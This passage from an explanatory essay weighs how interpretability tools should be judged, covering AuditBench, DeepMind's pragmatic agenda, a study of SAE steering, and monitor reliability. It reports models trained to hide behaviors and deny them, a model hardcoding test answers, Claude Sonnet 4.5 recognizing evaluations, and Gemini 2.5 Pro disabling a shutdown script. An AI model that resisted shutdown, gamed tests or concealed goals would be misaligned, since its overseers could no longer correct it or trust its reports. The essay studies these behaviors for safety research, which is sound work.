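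With only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. Success also doesn't show which tool made the difference. Finding that out would require giving some teams a tool's real labels and others shuffled labels or none. The same people can't repeat the test, because they now know the answer.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with AI agents so that they could repeat the audit many times. They gave 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviors each, such as favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess to it. In each run, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated one model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. The audit succeeded if another language model judged any guess to be right. They did 16 runs with each tool on each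 model.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Varied prompts for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Varied prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Varied openings that the model must continue in its answer | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

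The three most successful tools all used a second language model to write the prompts, and none of them used the tested model's internals. Tools that read or change activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it by almost 4 points on models with stronger training against confessing.

Some of the results behind those averages differ widely. One model was skeptical of AI regulation, and agents discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 when they also had an SAE's feature labels. Another model wrote code that simply returned the expected answers to impossible programming tests. The SAE's labels included a relevant one, about the "input/output format specifications" of competitive programming problems, but the agents did not know how to use it. They asked ordinary coding questions and missed the behavior.

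Sheshadri and colleagues found this gap for other tools too. While developing the tools, they had rated whether the output was informative about the hidden behavior, but informative output often did not help an agent. Tools could even do harm, as when models steered toward honesty often confessed to faults they did not have and the agents wasted time following up.

AuditBench tests every tool against a known right answer and a baseline, but it uses agents, so it cannot show how well people would do. It also has no placebo labels, such as shuffled ones, to test whether some of the improvement from 1 run to 8 came from labels prompting the agent to ask about more subjects. An agent that makes ten guesses without access to the model would be another useful baseline. Each tool had 896 runs, but these covered only 14 behaviors, so the results may not apply to other kinds of faults.

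### Is usefulness the better test?

Some researchers would judge interpretability by what it achieves, whether or not anyone understands the model. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) explains why and proposes measuring progress on "proxy tasks", problems that researchers can test today and that resemble ones they expect to face with more dangerous models.

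Nanda and colleagues' main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behavior on existing tests had fallen to 0%, but it had become better at recognizing that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not do better despite years of research on them. Nanda and colleagues stress that the researchers had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening in the model.

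This example also needs a control. Changing a model's activations can produce bad behavior that has nothing to do with awareness of tests, just as the steered models in AuditBench produced confessions to faults they did not have. Nanda and colleagues call this a core difficulty. Subtracting random directions of the same size would help rule out that possibility.

They also regret spending much of 2024 trying to make SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately with few features. They could not say what a lower reconstruction error would let anyone do. They learned more from practical tests, such as one that checked whether probes built on SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data and found that they mostly did not.

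Their position allows for understanding, because a proxy task can test it. Their examples of such tasks include searching for a hidden objective and finding a small change to a prompt that stops a model from deceiving people. In one of their investigations, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. They read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown came first, it always complied. They had stated a claim and tested it with an intervention, without examining the model's activations.

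### Do label scores predict useful features?

The choice of test would matter less if features with good labels were also the most useful ones. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared interpretability and usefulness for 90 SAEs on three language models. They scored interpretability by the labels' accuracy on a detection test.

The steering test measured usefulness by adding a feature's direction to the model's activations as it generated text. A second language model rated the text for the intended concept, how well it followed instructions, and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings and runs from 0 to 2.

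For every pair of SAEs, they checked whether the one with the higher interpretability score also had the higher steering score. Kendall's tau summarizes the result:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs that agree}-\text{pairs that disagree}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The correlation between label quality and steering performance was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the SAE with better labels was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest (0.54) in SAEs with about 50 features active at a time and disappeared in those with hundreds. Each group contained only 15 SAEs, so this pattern is uncertain.

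A weak relationship is unsurprising, because Huang and colleagues had already found that labels were a poor guide to which neurons to change in GPT-2 XL. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer the model's behavior.

Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's probabilities for the next token. On Gemma-2-2B, this raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328, still low on a scale that goes up to 2. The percentage gain was almost unrelated to interpretability (τ = −0.07). They conclude that the link between interpretability and usefulness disappears among the most effective features.

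That conclusion goes too far, because they compared interpretability with the gain from selection rather than with the final score. Suppose selection raises one SAE's steering score from 0.1 to 0.2 and another's from 0.2 to 0.4. Both gain 100%, but the second still scores twice as high. If it also has better labels, interpretability would predict the final score perfectly but wouldn't predict the gain at all.

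The study shows that a label score is a poor way to choose an SAE for steering. But steering is only one use of an SAE, and the test doesn't involve a human reader, so it can't show how much the labels would help someone investigate a model.

### Cases that no test has covered

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025), an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, defends the goal of fully understanding networks for two reasons. First, people sometimes can't distinguish between hypotheses from behavior alone, such as whether a model is cooperating or only pretending to. Second, future models will probably differ from current ones, so people need to know why a safety method works to tell when it will stop working.

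A simple calculation shows what testing can and can't establish. If a monitor catches all of 300 randomly chosen cases of misbehavior, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 1%:

$$0.99^{300}\approx 0.05$$

This applies only to cases from the same population. The monitor might miss every case from a new model that misbehaves in a different way, and testing it on another 300 cases of the old kind would not reveal this.

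*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) takes a position between the two. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on large teams of people and AIs trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects such tests to fail eventually as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial.

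Gao accepts that research needs measurable progress and proposes strict agreement tests. In one, a program predicts a feature's activations from its explanation and replaces the real activations with the predicted ones. The model should then work as well as before. This test would penalize shuffled labels, which reconstruction error does not. Gao writes that all existing techniques score zero on the strongest tests of this kind, so researchers have to use weaker ones.

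Gao also reports progress with models trained to have few connections. These models can perform some behaviors with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, whereas an explanation from 2022 needed more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. He says people can often fully understand the new circuits within a day, but his post includes no measurement of what they can predict afterward.

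One commenter on the post doubts that full understanding is possible. To answer a question about a network with certainty, a person would have to rule out any hidden structure that could change the answer, and large networks contain too much detail for that. If the goal is only to give more reliable answers, the commenter asks how that goal differs from the pragmatic approach.

An experiment could settle part of this dispute. Researchers could develop a monitor without using any examples of one kind of misbehavior, then ask people with and without an explanation to predict which cases of that kind the monitor will miss. If the explanation helps, it provides information that earlier tests did not. If it doesn't, the claim that understanding extends to new situations has failed in at least one case. Neither result would settle what happens with models far more capable than today's.

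### Uses that need one criterion or both

| Use | What has to agree | Does a person have to understand the explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic monitoring | Alarms with real misbehavior | No, unless a person must interpret the alarm |
| Steering or editing a model | Actual effects with intended ones | No |
| Human audit | The explanation with the model | Yes |
| Teaching a subject | The lesson with the subject | Yes |

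A monitor based on a probe can be useful even if nobody knows what the probe's direction in activation space represents. The monitor's builders need to show that it catches misbehavior on unfamiliar inputs, raises few false alarms and does better than simpler methods. They also need to choose the test cases carefully. Nanda and colleagues warn that a lie detector might get a perfect score on a benchmark by catching only models that openly say they should lie. An editing method needs similar evidence about its effects, including unintended ones.

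A reliable alarm is enough to stop a suspicious action automatically, but someone who wants to fix the cause has to know what to change. Lindsey writes that Anthropic increasingly needs to investigate unwanted behavior by its models, including cyberattacks on real people and systems, and to explain the causes clearly to the public. A wrong explanation could lead engineers to fix the wrong thing, and if only its authors could follow an explanation, no one else could check their conclusion.

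An auditor can sometimes work with less reliable explanations if they treat them only as suggestions and test them by other means. Anthropic treats the text from natural language autoencoders this way. False suggestions still waste time, as happened with the steered models in AuditBench.

Teaching is the clearest case in which agreement with the model may not matter. If a grandmaster plays better after studying a set of positions, the lesson has worked, even if AlphaZero represents those positions differently. In chess, game results can show whether the new ideas work. Schut and colleagues did not measure whether the grandmasters' play improved. They counted answers as correct when they matched AlphaZero's. In a field such as medicine, a lesson drawn from a model would need separate evidence from patients, because a clear explanation of a false rule would teach doctors the wrong thing.
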